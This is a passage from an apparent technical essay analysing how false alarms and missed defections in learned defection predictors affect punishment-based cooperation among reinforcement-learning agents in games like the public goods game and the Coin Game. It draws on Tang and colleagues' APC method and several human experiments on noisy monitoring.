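2. Such an agent can be extorted. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learns to make cooperation the copy's best reply while keeping the larger share of the reward for itself.
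3. When two agents that have learned to extort play each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating, and further training strengthens this.

An agent that knows from the start whom it is facing has no need to adapt during the game. Its partner then can't gain anything by influencing it, and selfish learning leads to mutual defection as usual. On this account, the agents cooperate because each responds to what the other does, not because they have judged each other trustworthy. Inferring the partner's type makes them responsive. A defection predictor that classified the partner perfectly at the start of the game might therefore do less for cooperation than one that keeps updating as the partner acts.

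The third step was fragile with A2C, the more standard of the two learning methods. Pairs of extorting agents at first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection. Inferring defection is also about as easy as it can be in this game, because both agents see every move and the rules define which moves are defections. In a grid game with a local view, the network would have to learn what counts as harm and who caused it before it could learn how to respond.

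## How detection errors change the incentive to cooperate

A defection predictor's hit rate $h$ is the share of real defections that it flags, and its false-alarm rate $f$ is the share of cooperative actions that it flags. A perfect predictor has $h = 1$ and $f = 0$. Both rates affect whether a selfish target cooperates, because the target compares the consequences of defecting with those of cooperating.

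### Fines in the public goods game

Tang and colleagues work out this comparison for APC in the public goods game, on the assumption that detection is perfect. Contributing costs a player its endowment $e$ and returns $er/n$, while free-riding brings a fine of $\delta$ from each of the other $n-1$ players. The return from other players' contributions is the same in both cases, and so is the cost of punishing others, so neither affects the choice. A learner that follows the slope of its expected reward will contribute more and more often if

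$$\frac{er}{n} - e + (n-1)\delta > 0.$$

With $n = 5$, $e = 1$ and $r = 3$, the left side is $4\delta - 0.4$, so any fine above 0.1 is enough. Tang and colleagues state that APC agents converge to mutual cooperation, but their proof only works for fines above this level. The proof also assumes that agents punish. APC applies its punishment rule automatically, so an agent can't avoid the cost $c$ by leaving the punishing to others.

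The condition is easy to extend to imperfect predictors. A free-rider now expects to lose $(n-1)\delta h$ in fines and a contributor expects to lose $(n-1)\delta f$, so contributing pays if

$$\frac{er}{n} - e + (n-1)\delta(h - f) > 0.$$

For the same parameters, $\delta(h-f)$ must exceed 0.1.

| Fine $\delta$ | Gap $h - f$ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 (impossible) |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 |
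| 0.7 (Tang and colleagues' setting) | 0.14 |
| 1.4 | 0.07 |

Deterrence depends only on the gap between the two rates, $h - f$. A predictor with $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.6$ deters free-riding exactly as well as one with $h = 0.3$ and $f = 0$. A predictor that flags actions at random has $h = f$ and deters nothing, however large the fine. A predictor can also learn to rate contributing as the harmful action if it trains on another agent's recorded actions without a correction. In that case, $h - f$ is negative and larger fines make free-riding more attractive.

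The two rates are averages over the four observers, so not every observer has to be accurate. At $\delta = 0.7$, one perfect observer is enough if the other three never punish or punish at random, because its fine alone exceeds the 0.4 that a free-rider saves.

In a game with two actions, APC's flagging rule links the two rates. The predictor's two probabilities add up to 1, so unless they are equal, exactly one is above the threshold of 0.5. The predictor therefore flags either contributing or free-riding in every situation, even when the probabilities are close. If it flags the right action in a share $x$ of situations, and contributors and free-riders face the same situations, then $h = x$ and $f = 1 - x$. The predictor has to be right in more than 57% of situations at $\delta = 0.7$ and in more than 75% at $\delta = 0.2$. Every false alarm carries the full fine because the flagged action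 always has the higher probability.

APC also punishes less often when earlier fines haven't reduced the target's defections. If it punishes flagged actions with probability $p$, the condition becomes $p\,\delta(h-f) > 0.1$. Prediction errors can weaken deterrence here, because a cooperator that keeps setting off false alarms produces the same record as a defector that ignores fines, so APC punishes it less often.

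### What false alarms cost a cooperative group

When everyone contributes, each player gains 2 per round. False alarms then cost each player

$$(n-1)\,f\,(\delta + c)$$

per round, since it pays fines for other players' mistakes and punishment costs for its own. With $f = 0.1$, $\delta = c = 0.7$ and punishment at full intensity, this comes to $4 \times 0.1 \times 1.4 = 0.56$, or 28% of the gain from cooperating, although nobody has defected.

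At $f = 0.36$, the loss reaches 2 and cancels the whole gain. The two-action rule then gives a hit rate of 0.64 and a gap of 0.28, still twice what deterrence requires. Each player does better by contributing, yet the group ends up no better off than if nobody had contributed or punished. A high rate of contribution is therefore weak evidence that punishment made the group better off. The group totals that Tang and colleagues report include only rewards from the game itself, not fines or punishment costs, so they wouldn't show this loss.

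A smaller fine reduces the waste. For a predictor with $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a fine of just over 0.125 would deter free-riding and reduce each player's payoff by about 0.1 per round instead of 0.56 (again with $c = \delta$). But contributing would then be only slightly better than free-riding, and a learner might not detect the difference.

Tang and colleagues' simulations suggest that learners need some margin. They trained APC agents with fines and punishment costs from 0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.1. The agents reached full cooperation at every cost when the fine was at least 0.3, but at a fine of 0.2 only when the cost was 0.4 or less. The theory predicts cooperation at 0.2 whatever the cost, because the cost drops out of the comparison, yet Tang and colleagues call these results highly consistent with it.

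Detection errors can't easily explain this difference. If the extended condition holds, the success at $\delta = 0.2$ with low costs means that $h - f$ was above 0.5. The predictor learns from the game's reward, excluding fines and punishment costs, so a higher cost shouldn't have made it less accurate. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that a small fine deters too little while a high cost makes cooperation harder to learn. This is plausible because the agents learn from rewards that vary from round to round. At $\delta = 0.2$, contributing is better by 0.4 per round, but an agent that punishes four free-riders at a cost of 1.4 each pays 5.6 in that round. Swings that large could easily hide the small advantage of contributing.

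### Tit-for-tat with errors

Observers that respond to defection by withdrawing their own cooperation have a bigger problem with errors, because a mistaken response looks like a defection to the partner. Consider two tit-for-tat players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each misreads the partner's last move with probability $\varepsilon$. (The calculation is the same if the players read moves correctly but make the wrong move by accident.) Suppose a player cooperates with probability $x_t$ in round $t$. Its partner then cooperates in the next round with probability

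$$x_{t+1} = (1-\varepsilon)\,x_t + \varepsilon\,(1 - x_t).$$

The distance between $x_t$ and ½ shrinks by a factor of $1 - 2\varepsilon$ each round, so in the long run both players cooperate half the time, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Their moves in any one round are also independent, because each goes back through a separate chain of copied moves. The four outcomes are therefore equally likely, and each player averages

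$$\frac{3 + 0 + 5 + 1}{4} = 2.25$$

points per round instead of 3. A lower error rate only delays the decline. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the distance from ½ halves about every 34 rounds.

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) describes how errors move two tit-for-tat players into an inefficient cycle. After one mistake, the players take turns defecting and average 2.5 points. The next mistake is equally likely to restore mutual cooperation or to produce mutual defection.

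The result changes if the two kinds of error have different rates. A player whose partner has cooperated now defects with probability $f$, and one whose partner has defected cooperates with probability $1 - h$. The long-run rate of cooperation is

$$x = \frac{1-h}{1-h+f},$$

and the average payoff is $1 + 3x - x^2$. If the players catch every defection but make even a few false alarms, $x$ is 0 and they end up defecting forever, because nothing ever restores cooperation. Missed defections help here because they end the retaliation.

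Generous tit-for-tat produces the same effect on purpose. It cooperates after the partner cooperates, and after a defection it still cooperates with some probability $g$. If $g$ is too high, a partner can exploit it. A partner that defects once gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round, it loses 3 points with probability $1 - g$, because it cooperates while the generous player retaliates. Defecting once doesn't pay if

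$$3(1-g) \geq 2, \quad \text{so} \quad g \leq \tfrac13.$$

Defecting in every round earns $5g + (1-g) = 1 + 4g$, which is no more than 3 when $g \leq ½$. The first limit, $g \leq ⅓$, is stricter, so a generous player can forgive up to a third of defections. This assumes that errors are very rare and that the partner values the next round as much as the current one.

With detection errors, a defection raises the chance of retaliation only by $(h-f)(1-g)$, so the condition becomes

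$$(h - f)(1 - g) \geq \tfrac23.$$

An observer with a less accurate predictor can therefore forgive less before other agents lose the incentive to cooperate, although it needs to forgive more. Even without forgiveness, a tit-for-tat player needs $h - f$ to be at least 0.67, compared with 0.14 for APC at its usual fine. APC's designer can raise the fine to make up for a weak predictor, but the game's payoffs fix the tit-for-tat player's penalty.

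| False alarms $f$ | Hits $h$ | Forgiveness $g$ | Long-run cooperation | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0 | 91% | 2.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 98% | 2.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 75% | 2.69 |

At a 1% error rate, forgiveness recovers nearly all of the loss. At a 10% error rate, the highest forgiveness rate that still deters a single defection is about 0.17, which recovers a little over half of the loss.

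### Public and private signals

Economists say a game has imperfect monitoring when players don't observe each other's actions directly, only signals that depend partly on chance. Monitoring is public if all players see the same signals and private if each player sees its own. Agents with local views and separate predictors have private monitoring.

Cooperation can survive under public monitoring. Green and Porter (1984) constructed equilibria with trigger strategies, in which players cooperate until a bad signal sets off a punishment. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved a version of the "folk theorem" for games with imperfect public signals. Under this theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperative outcomes if the signals contain enough statistical information about the players' actions.

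Reacting to every bad signal is expensive, though. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give an example in which mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.9, and each player's signal is wrong with probability 0.1. If the players defect forever after the first bad signal, cooperation breaks down with probability $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ in every round. The average payoff $V$ then satisfies

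$$V = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.81\,V,$$

which gives 0.37, little more than a third of the payoff from full cooperation.

The players can do much better by ignoring most bad signals. In this game, a defector gains 0.357 in the current round, and its defection raises the probability of a bad signal from 0.19 to 0.91. After a bad signal, the players can use a shared random draw to decide whether to switch to permanent defection. A switching probability of about 0.061 is just enough to deter defection, and the average payoff rises to 0.91. But the players have to switch together, which they can do only because both see the signals and the draw.

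Players can't coordinate this way when their signals are private. Suppose red is sure that blue is cooperating, and knows that blue will retaliate if it sees a defection. If red then gets a bad signal about blue, the signal must be an error. If red retaliates, blue will probably see a defection and start punishing, but if red does nothing, they will probably go on cooperating, so red prefers to ignore the signal. Blue can work this out too, and can then defect once without being punished. Aoyagi and colleagues explain that any equilibrium with some cooperation must therefore involve randomised strategies.

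One solution is for each player to randomise so that the other is indifferent between cooperating and defecting after any history. Neither player then needs to guess what the other has seen. In the simplest version, a player cooperates more often after a good signal than after a bad one, and Aoyagi and colleagues derive the required difference in the probability of cooperating. In their game, the difference is 0.37 with 10% errors and 0.29 with none. As with generous tit-for-tat, a less accurate observer has to respond more strongly to deter defection.

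APC agents don't have red's dilemma, because they punish by rule, even in doubtful cases that an agent with a choice would prefer to let go. For agents that can choose, *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives a limit on how strong their incentives can be. The limit covers public and private signals and depends on how much players discount the future, how precise the monitoring is and how much payoffs vary in equilibrium.

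### How people respond to noisy behaviour

Fudenberg and colleagues had 278 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which each intended move had a 1 in 8 chance of turning into its opposite. Players saw their partner's actual move but not whether it was intended. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment.

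When the benefit was 3, no equilibrium with cooperation existed and people cooperated in 32% of rounds. In the other three treatments, they cooperated in 49–61% of rounds. After a partner's first defection, they kept cooperating in about two thirds of cases. Many said afterwards that they had assumed it was an error.

Fudenberg and colleagues also tested lower error rates at the highest benefit, with another 106 people. A "lenient" player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection, and a "forgiving" player returned to cooperation after punishing the partner.

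| Error rate | Cooperation | Lenient | Forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People became more lenient when errors were possible, and at the lower error rate they cooperated about as much as without errors. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that in the three treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, only 6–9% of players used tit-for-tat, while about 60% used lenient strategies. A common one was tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. A partner can easily exploit it by alternating between defecting and cooperating, but few people seem to have tried this. The entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in FORRT's replication database lists one successful replication of the study, from 2016.

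The errors in that experiment affected the moves themselves, so both players always agreed on what had happened. Aoyagi and colleagues tested errors in observation, which are closer to a predictor's mistakes. Their 206 participants played the game described above, with payoffs rescaled. In the last four games of each session, participants who saw their partner's actual moves cooperated in 46% of rounds, compared with 58% for those who saw public signals and 46% for those who saw private signals. The difference between public and private signals wasn't statistically significant. Private signals therefore reduced cooperation much less than the theory might suggest, although the players knew the exact error rate and had only one partner to judge.

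People also responded less strongly to noisy signals, whereas the simplest randomised equilibrium requires them to respond more strongly. They seem to have sustained cooperation by giving each other the benefit of the doubt.

### People who punish on noisy evidence

People are much less careful with fines. In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010), groups of four played a public goods game for ten rounds. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every member. Players then saw a figure for each other member's contribution, which was correct with a probability of 1, 0.9 or 0.5 and otherwise random. The computer drew the figures separately for each observer, so two players could see different contributions for the same person. A player could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. Comparison groups couldn't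 punish.

The last two columns show how much of the possible gain from cooperation the groups achieved after subtracting fines and punishment costs.

| Accuracy of the figures | Punishment possible? | Average contribution | Gain, rounds 1–5 | Gain, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 42% | 69% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 12% | 8% |
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 55% | 37% |
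| 50% | No | 8.8 | 54% | 34% |

At 90% accuracy, people contributed almost as much as with perfect information, but their groups' earnings didn't later rise as they did with accurate punishment. At 50% accuracy, groups that could punish ended up far worse off than groups that couldn't. As in the calculation for APC, false alarms can cancel the gains even when contributions stay high.

Grechenig and colleagues found that people punished more often when they were less sure, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Players punished in 12.8% of possible cases with perfect information and in 25.2% at 50% accuracy. The average punishment fell from 2.20 to 1.84 points, but this was far too little to offset the higher frequency.

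Punishing the wrong person also lowered that person's contribution in the next round. For each point of punishment, players who had contributed less than average raised their contribution by about 0.7 tokens, while the others lowered theirs by about 0.5. These reactions were about the same at all levels of accuracy, so contributors don't seem to have excused a fine because it might have been a mistake. The extended condition for APC leaves out these reactions because it assumes that a fine changes behaviour only by changing expected reward.

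Ten rounds may be too few for the benefits of punishment to exceed its cost. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran 50 rounds with groups of three. In each round, each of the 339 participants either kept 20 tokens or contributed all of them, which gave every group member 10 tokens. In the noisy treatments, the public record showed a contribution as "no contribution" 10% of the time but never showed a free-rider as a contributor, so $h = 1$ and $f = 0.1$. One token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target in the regular version and 6 in the strong version.

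The last column of the table gives the difference between free-riders' and contributors' average fines, calculated from Ambrus and Greiner's averages. The calculation leaves out a cap on losses in the regular version.

| Public record | Punishment | Average contribution | Net earnings per round | Extra fines for free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | None | 5.6 | 22.8 | – |
| Accurate | Regular | 12.4 | 23.7 | 3.4 |
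| Accurate | Strong | 17.6 | 25.5 | 8.2 |
| Noisy | None | 4.0 | 22.0 | – |
| Noisy | Regular | 9.6 | 19.1 | 4.9 |
| Noisy | Strong | 16.0 | 23.5 | 7.6 |

With a noisy record and regular punishment, people earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Strong punishment brought earnings back to about the level without punishment, because it raised contributions enough to offset the losses. The evidence that regular punishment made people worse off than no punishment is weaker than the averages suggest, because the loss was significant in a regression but not in a simple comparison of group averages ($p = 0.319$).

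In the noisy regular treatment, a contributor lost about 1.8 tokens per round to fines, but only about 0.5 of this came from the heavier punishment that followed a wrong record. Players also punished people with a clean record more than in the accurate treatment, and there were more free-riders to punish. A calculation that counts only false alarms, like the one for APC, may therefore greatly underestimate the loss from noise among agents that react to punishment.

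The last column also shows a limit of the extended condition. Contributing cost a player 10 tokens in every treatment, always more than the extra fines for free-riding. A player who considered only the current round should have free-ridden throughout, yet with strong punishment people contributed at least 80% of the time. They were more likely to contribute if the other members had done so in the previous round, so the prospect of losing others' cooperation may also have deterred free-riding.

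A group can also decide on punishments together. *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) found that majority votes led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, with both accurate and noisy records. This was mainly because contributors were punished less often than when members acted alone. A vote can't correct an error in a record that everybody shares, but it can correct some errors if observers make them independently, as separate predictors might. If three such observers each had a false-alarm rate of 10%, a majority would wrongly convict a cooperator in 2.8% of cases.

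In the extended condition, a larger fine can make up for a lower hit rate, because only the product $\delta(h-f)$ matters. People may not treat the two as interchangeable. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, studied a game in which one player could take from another and a third could punish on uncertain evidence. Potential offenders responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment but not to its severity. *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (2010) likewise found that sanctions failed to promote cooperation in a public goods game when enforcement was unlikely. Learning agents could also fail to respond to large fines that come very rarely, but for a different reason. An agent may train for many rounds without connecting such a fine to free-riding.

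## What the punishment experiments show about predictor accuracy

Tang and colleagues tested their predictor only as part of complete APC agents, and they mostly report how much reward those agents earned. These rewards are therefore only indirect evidence of the predictor's accuracy. They also depend on the rule that sets how often APC punishes, which changes in response to the predictor's mistakes.

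### When APC stops punishing

APC divides play into windows of $L$ steps, numbered from 0. Let $d_s$ be the share of the target's actions that the observer's predictor flags in window $s$. The observer treats its punishment in that window as ineffective if

$$d_s \geq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \big(d_s \geq d_{s-1} \ \text{ or } \ |d_s - \bar d_s| < \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\bar d_s$ is the average over all earlier windows and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. In other words, flags are still fairly common, and they either haven't dropped since the last window or are close to their long-run average. In window $m$, the observer punishes each flagged action with probability

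$$p_m = 1 - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{s=1}^{m-1} I_s,$$

where $I_s$ is 1 for an ineffective window and 0 for an effective one. Windows 0 and 1 count as effective by default, and $p$ is 1 in both.

Suppose the target defects at every step and the predictor catches it every time. Then $d_s = 1$ throughout, and every window from the second onwards is ineffective. By window $m$ there have been $m - 2$ of these, so

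$$p_m = 1 - \frac{m-2}{m-1} = \frac{1}{m-1}.$$

The probability is 1 in window 2, ½ in window 3 and 0.1 in window 11. If window 1 didn't count as effective by default, the probability would be 0 from window 2 on. Over the first 100 windows, the observer punishes about as much as it would in 7 windows with probability 1. In the public goods game, with a punishment cost of 0.7, an observer facing four constant free-riders would lose about 0.20 per round on average instead of 2.8.

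The calculation assumes a constant rate of flags. In Stag Hunt, the number of hares an agent catches varies by chance, so a defector that ignores punishment will still catch fewer hares than before in about half the windows. If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the observer counts each of these drops as a success, and $p$ settles near ½ instead of falling towards zero. A larger $\varepsilon$ prevents this, because the observer then counts punishment as ineffective in a window close to the long-run average, even after a drop.

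Agents save money when they give up on punishing stubborn defectors, but this also lets defectors profit by holding out. A free-rider among four APC agents with perfect predictors saves 0.4 per round and pays $2.8p$ in fines. From window 8 onwards, the fines no longer exceed its savings, and after 45 windows it is ahead overall if the others keep contributing. An ordinary learner probably wouldn't hold out that long, because it adjusts to the heavy fines at the start. *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (2017) describes a similar tension in a game between a thief and a victim who can retaliate. Flexible behaviour helps a player deal with different opponents, but in competitive games it can lead to systematically bad choices.

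All past windows have equal weight, so the probability changes slowly after a long history. If a target cooperates for 100 windows and then defects for 10, the observer still punishes it with probability 0.91. If it defects for 100 windows, $p$ takes nearly 100 cooperative windows to return to ½.

### False alarms have the same effect

Suppose the target always cooperates, but the predictor wrongly flags 10% of its actions in every window. If $\varepsilon$ is below 0.1, every window from the second onwards is again ineffective, and $p_m$ is again $1/(m-1)$. The rule uses only the flags, so it responds to these errors as it would to persistent defection.

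Lowering $p$ limits the waste from false alarms. With fines and costs of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 10%, each member of a cooperative group loses 0.56 per round at first, but only 0.056 by window 11. However, the same $p$ applies to real defections. With a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, deterrence in the public goods game requires $p$ to be above 0.18, and it drops below that in window 7. If the target then starts to free-ride, the share of its actions that are flagged jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule treats this jump as another failure of punishment, so $p$ keeps falling when the observer needs to punish more.

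A false-alarm rate just below $\varepsilon$ has the opposite effect, because every window then counts as effective and $p$ stays at 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a rate of 4% would reduce each player's payoff by 0.22 per round indefinitely. A rate of 10% would reduce it by less than that from window 4 onwards. A less accurate predictor could therefore lower payoffs less in the long run, but only because it had stopped deterring anyone. Tang and colleagues give neither $\varepsilon$ nor the window length, so it is unclear which case applies to their agents.

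The observer's own reward could help distinguish correct flags from false alarms. The observer should earn less after flagged actions than after unflagged ones in similar situations if the flags are correct, but not if they are false alarms. APC doesn't make this comparison, which would still give the wrong answer where a hidden third agent causes the loss.

### The tests and the ablation

Tang and colleagues tested APC in the public goods game and in four grid games (the Coin Game, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Foraging) with 2 to 12 agents. They compared it with seven other methods and trained each method with five random seeds. Four of the seven were general learning methods with a punishment action added: independent learners, LOLA, D3C (which mixes the agents' rewards), and a method that rewards agents for influencing each other. The other three were designed around punishment. APC learned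 fastest in the Coin Game and Snowdrift, and earned the most in Stag Hunt and Foraging.

The comparison of learning speed may make APC look faster than it is. Its predictor trains before the policies do, and it's unclear whether the learning curves include the experience used for that training. APC also requires the designer to know the game's payoffs, since Tang and colleagues set each fine to offset what an agent could gain by defecting.

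Tang and colleagues ran two ablations, which are more relevant to the predictor. An ablation removes one part of a method to see how much it matters. In the first, a randomly initialised network replaced the trained predictor. In the second, APC kept its predictor but punished flagged actions with probability 1. The table gives the group's total reward from the game.

| Game | Full APC | Random network as predictor | Punishment probability fixed at 1 |
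|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 18.96 | 0.014 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 439 | 61 | 439 |

The trained predictor clearly matters, but the low totals in the middle column mean different things in different games. In Snowdrift, clearing a pile brings the group $4 \times 6 - 4 = 20$ points, so agents with random predictors still cleared about 1.6 of the six piles per game. In the Coin Game, a total of 0.01 could mean that the agents collected hardly any coins, or that they collected every coin they could reach, since Kong and colleagues note that the gains and losses from indiscriminate collecting cancel out on average. In Stag Hunt, the agents caught almost nothing, not even hares.

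The random network is also an odd comparison. Untrained networks usually give all actions nearly equal probabilities, so some actions end up slightly above the threshold, and APC's scaling gives each of these nearly the full fine. A fixed network also flags the same action whenever the same situation recurs, so agents can learn to avoid whatever it flags. The ablation therefore compares a good rule with an arbitrary, harshly enforced one. A predictor that is mostly right but noisy could produce quite different results.

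Fixing the punishment probability at 1 changed the totals by less than 0.2%. Tang and colleagues explain that agents trained together learn to avoid punishment, so few flagged actions remain and it hardly matters how often the observer punishes them. The adaptive probability did matter against opponents that follow fixed rules. When APC agents played with constant defectors in the public goods game and Stag Hunt, full APC gradually punished less, while the version without the adaptive probability kept punishing at a high rate.

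### What the high scores imply

The Coin Game provides the best evidence that the predictor was accurate. A theft earns blue 1 point, and the only possible punisher can fine it 1.1. Let $h$ be the chance of a fine for a theft and $f$ the chance of a fine for another move from the same position. The theft is the worse move only if $1.1(h - f)$ exceeds 1, so $h - f$ must be above about 0.91. Tang and colleagues report that APC agents learned to leave each other's coins alone. If the fines were the reason, the predictors must have flagged nearly every theft and very few of the alternatives, and the victim must nearly always have had the thief in view.

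This applies only when a theft is possible. On most steps blue isn't next to a red coin, and if the predictor flagged all of blue's moves equally often on those steps, blue would have no reason to change its behaviour. Blue would still be fined, and red would still be charged for imposing the fines. So the predictor could have made many false alarms on those steps without affecting the reported total.

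The scores in Snowdrift and Stag Hunt are weaker evidence. They are close to the maximum totals (120 for clearing all six piles and 20 for catching two stags), but Kong and colleagues nearly reached the same totals with LASE, which uses gifts instead of fines. Kong and colleagues also consider the dilemma less intense in these two games than in the Coin Game. In Stag Hunt, an agent that expects help with a stag can earn 5 points instead of 1, so once some agents hunt stags, the rest need little pressure to join them.

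Foraging is the hardest result to interpret, because a predictor trained on immediate reward shouldn't detect the delayed harm from forbidden berries at all.

### Unmeasured errors and uncounted costs

Tang and colleagues don't report the predictor's hit rate or false-alarm rate, and their tests against fixed opponents come closest to measuring them. In the first two windows, $p$ is 1, so the rate at which APC punishes a constant cooperator is the predictor's false-alarm rate for that opponent. They plot the punishment rates and describe them as low for cooperators and high for defectors. But a cooperator that follows a fixed rule probably encounters only a small share of the situations a learning agent does, and the tests cover only two of the games.

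The rate of punishment is harder to interpret later in these tests, because it falls both when an opponent learns to cooperate and when APC gives up on an opponent that doesn't. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) uses more informative measurements. In its simulations, agents that break a taboo become visibly marked, and the researchers count punishments of marked and unmarked agents separately. Agents first learned to punish unmarked agents less, and the group's total reward rose. The researchers also note that agents may spend less time marked either because they break fewer taboos or because others punish them sooner, which removes the mark.

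The totals for APC also leave out fines and punishment costs. In the Coin Game, each full punishment takes 2.2 points from the pair, so about 11 per game would cancel the total of 24.6. In Foraging, each takes 1.4 points, so about 314 would cancel the total of 439. That is a lot for two agents, but 12 agents form 132 pairs of observer and target. If they could all see each other, they would reach 314 punishments in fewer than three steps of everyone punishing everyone.

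There is no sign that APC agents wasted this much. They learn from rewards that include the fines, so they have a reason to avoid fines when they can. But they can't avoid fines from false alarms that occur whatever they do, and they can't choose not to punish in order to keep the reward they lose by punishing. The published totals would look the same with or without this waste.

The experiments also don't show how accurate a predictor has to be, because Tang and colleagues tested only a trained network and a random one. They could find out by reversing a known share of the trained network's verdicts. Under the extended deterrence condition, contributing to the public goods game with a fine of 0.7 should remain the better choice until 43% of the verdicts are wrong. The group's earnings after fines should collapse earlier, at about 36%. Learners that contribute only when the advantage is large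 enough might stop cooperating before either point.

### A frozen predictor facing agents that keep learning

APC freezes the predictor before policy training, so the other agents face a fixed standard. This makes both the standard and its gaps easier to learn. Suppose that blue approaches red coins from the side in 95% of thefts, and the predictor flags 98% of those. In the other 5%, blue comes from above, which was rare in the training data, and the predictor flags only half of them. The overall hit rate is then about 96%.

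With a fine of 1.1, blue loses an average of 1.08 points for a theft from the side and 0.55 for a theft from above. Either theft gains it 1 point, so it learns to steal only from above. The hit rate on the remaining thefts is then 50%, although the network hasn't changed. A hit rate measured before policy training can therefore greatly overestimate the hit rate afterwards, because learning agents stop committing the defections that the predictor catches.

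Agents could exploit other gaps in the same way, for example by defecting out of view or by taking a milder harmful action when a worse one is also available. False alarms can also change, because the predictor's LSTM layer processes the history of play. If the training data came from agents that moved mostly at random, the histories of trained cooperators will look quite different. Tang and colleagues don't report retesting the predictor after the policies had trained.

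The high total in Snowdrift doesn't rule out exploitation. Six cleared piles are worth 120 points to the group no matter who clears them. If one agent clears all six, it earns $36 - 24 = 12$ points, while each of the other three earns 36 without clearing any. This could have happened, since a predictor that learns from the observer's reward tends to miss a free-rider when another agent clears the pile. Rewards for each agent would show whether it did.

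This is less likely in the Coin Game, because agents can't pass the burden to a third player and the total reward would fall if thefts continued.

Continuing to train the predictor also has risks. In Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier norm model, agents learn what to punish while they learn how to act, so the standard they enforce can shift along with the behaviour they are judging. A compromise would be to retrain APC's predictor occasionally on data that includes some random play, so that rare defections still appear. Nobody seems to have tested this with APC.

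### Punishers that use other signals

In *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*, Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021) built agents that punish without any model of harm. At each step, an agent chooses its own move and a move to penalise. If its partner makes that move, the partner pays the agent a fine. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of simple learners with this option consistently reached mutual cooperation after about 500 steps. In a public goods game with 32, 64 or 128 agents, paired at random at each step, more than 90% cooperated. Without fines, cooperation was low and unstable.

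We can use the published averages for 64 agents to estimate roughly how accurately they punished. About 50 cooperated and penalised defection, about 10 cooperated and penalised cooperation, and about 4 defected and penalised cooperation. An agent that defected therefore had about a 79% chance of meeting a partner that would fine it, while an agent that cooperated had about a 22% chance. The gap, $h - f$, is about 0.57. An agent loses only 0.97 points by contributing and the fine was 160, so a gap of about 0.006 would have been enough to make cooperation the better choice. Cooperation can therefore remain high even when more than one in five cooperative moves are fined.

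These fines don't reduce the group's total, because the punisher receives what the target loses. But an agent earns most by penalising the move its partner is most likely to make, whether or not that move is harmful. With about 60 of 64 agents cooperating, penalising cooperation would bring in about 150 points per step and penalising defection only about 10, so the 50 agents that kept penalising defection gave up a lot of reward. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the two-player game with fines has no stable equilibrium, and suggest that learning may have settled on cooperation because the agents gradually stopped exploring. If so, the cooperation might not last among agents that keep exploring.

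Tang and colleagues used this method as a baseline and found that it did worse than plain independent learners in Snowdrift, Stag Hunt and Foraging. They say that agents were distracted from the game by the reward for punishing. This is plausible, because forecasting another agent's next step in a grid game is easier than clearing snow and doesn't reveal whether the step is harmful. They call the reward for punishing a "pseudo-reward", though in the original method it is taken from the target's reward. They don't make clear whether their version kept this transfer.

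*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) studies direct punishment among learning agents. Tang and colleagues group it with methods that need extra support for punishment to be effective, such as a reputation system or the assumption that punishing can create positive incentives. They call it unrealistic to assume that punishing directly rewards the punisher, but APC also makes the strong assumption that its agents follow the punishment rule whether or not it is in their interest. APC's success shows what the predictor can do when enforcement is guaranteed. If agents could choose, even those that knew for certain who had defected might not learn to punish when doing so lowered their own reward.

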